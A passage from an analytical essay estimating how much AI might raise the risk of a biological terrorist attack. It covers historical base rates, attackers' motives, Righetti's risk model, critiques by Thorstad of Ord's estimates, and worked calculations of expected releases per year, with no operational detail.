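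The record is more useful for ruling out very high levels of motivation. Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year, yet attacks remain rare. Righetti's estimate for biologists is a 0.35 per cent chance of an attack per year. If the true figure were ten times as high, there would still be a 41 per cent chance of 25 years without an attack. If it were 100 times as high, 25 years without one would be almost impossible, provided that someone would have noticed an attack. Many people with the skill clearly do not want to use it this way, but we cannot tell from the record whether the wish to do so is very rare or ten times more common than that.

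Failed attempts are also easy to miss. Public sources record about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of people who intend to use it exceeds ten a year, at least 30 times as many. Adding failures to the record does not change λ, because more attempts with the same number of successes means that each attempt is less likely to work. But it also means that more people might succeed if the work became easier.

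### Do terrorists want a pandemic?

Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible. Righetti notes that many want attention for a cause, which they can get with much less work from a bomb or an assassination. A contagious disease may also kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, and COVID-19 does not seem to have increased their interest in biological weapons.

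These reasons apply less to someone acting alone, who has fewer allies to protect. Some online communities openly discuss using pathogens and accept that many people would die. Terrorist methods also come in waves, so one well-publicized attack could inspire others.

Skill and motive are likely to rise together, because better odds of success would tempt more people to try, and the effects of the two multiply. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' laboratory success rises to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if the share of graduates who would attempt an attack rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

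The same interaction could make safeguards more effective. If a safeguard halved graduates' chance of success, and the lower odds deterred half of the would-be attackers among them, the risk from graduates would fall by three quarters.

### Have researchers exaggerated the risk?

Sceptics question the inputs more than the arithmetic. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on whether AI increases the danger and found the studies immature, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. The novice trial addresses part of this criticism, and its main result is closer to what sceptics expected than to what most forecasters predicted.

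Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, criticizes a much more extreme claim from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, that there is a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will permanently destroy humanity's prospects by 2100. Thorstad finds that Ord presents facts that sceptics already accept, such as laboratory leaks and the spread of cheap biotechnology, but no argument that they justify so high a number. He also cites an expert on the Soviet Union's large bioweapons programme, who says that even this programme did not produce a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

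The two sides also disagree about Aum Shinrikyo's motives. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that the cult sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, and Thorstad says this is false. This matters because the cult is one of the very few known groups that had money, trained scientists and a willingness to kill at random.

Thorstad's criticism does not apply to the forecasts of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, which is a far smaller event than the end of humanity. It also does not affect proportionality. Ord's estimate implies a λ of about 0.03 by 2100, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model of terrorism implies roughly 0.0001, about 300 times less. With either figure, halving λ would halve the risk of extinction or permanent collapse. The dispute does affect how much money and inconvenience that halving would be worth.

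The main reply to the sceptics is that attacks have been rare because they are difficult, and that technology is making them easier. One reader of Thorstad's post objected that nobody today could have empirical evidence about how dangerous amateur biology will be in 2085. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their own estimates rely on history and so leave out the main source of future risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that if many malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

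A weakness of this reply is that people can use it to excuse any lack of evidence. It is most convincing when it comes with a testable prediction, such as that novices will succeed more often when researchers repeat the laboratory trial with newer models.

If the reply is right, partial reductions could also stop being proportional. Righetti's model gives an idea of how far things would have to go. Imagine that AI made laboratory success certain for everyone in the model, while the other inputs stayed as they are in his AI scenario. Multiplying the number of people in each group by the share who would try and the chance that they overcome the practical obstacles gives the expected number of releases per year:

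graduates: 20 million × 0.06 per million × 0.26 = 0.31

others: 200 million × 0.02 per million × 0.26 = 1.04

biologists: 150,000 × 0.3 per million × 0.65 = 0.03

That makes 1.38 releases a year. With a 20 per cent chance that each starts an epidemic, λ would be about 0.28 a year, or 2.8 over a decade. Halving λ would cut the ten-year risk from 94 to 75 per cent, a fall of only a fifth. This scenario has about 26 times the risk of Righetti's own. It also assumes that the rate stays constant, although governments would probably build much stronger defences after the first such epidemic.
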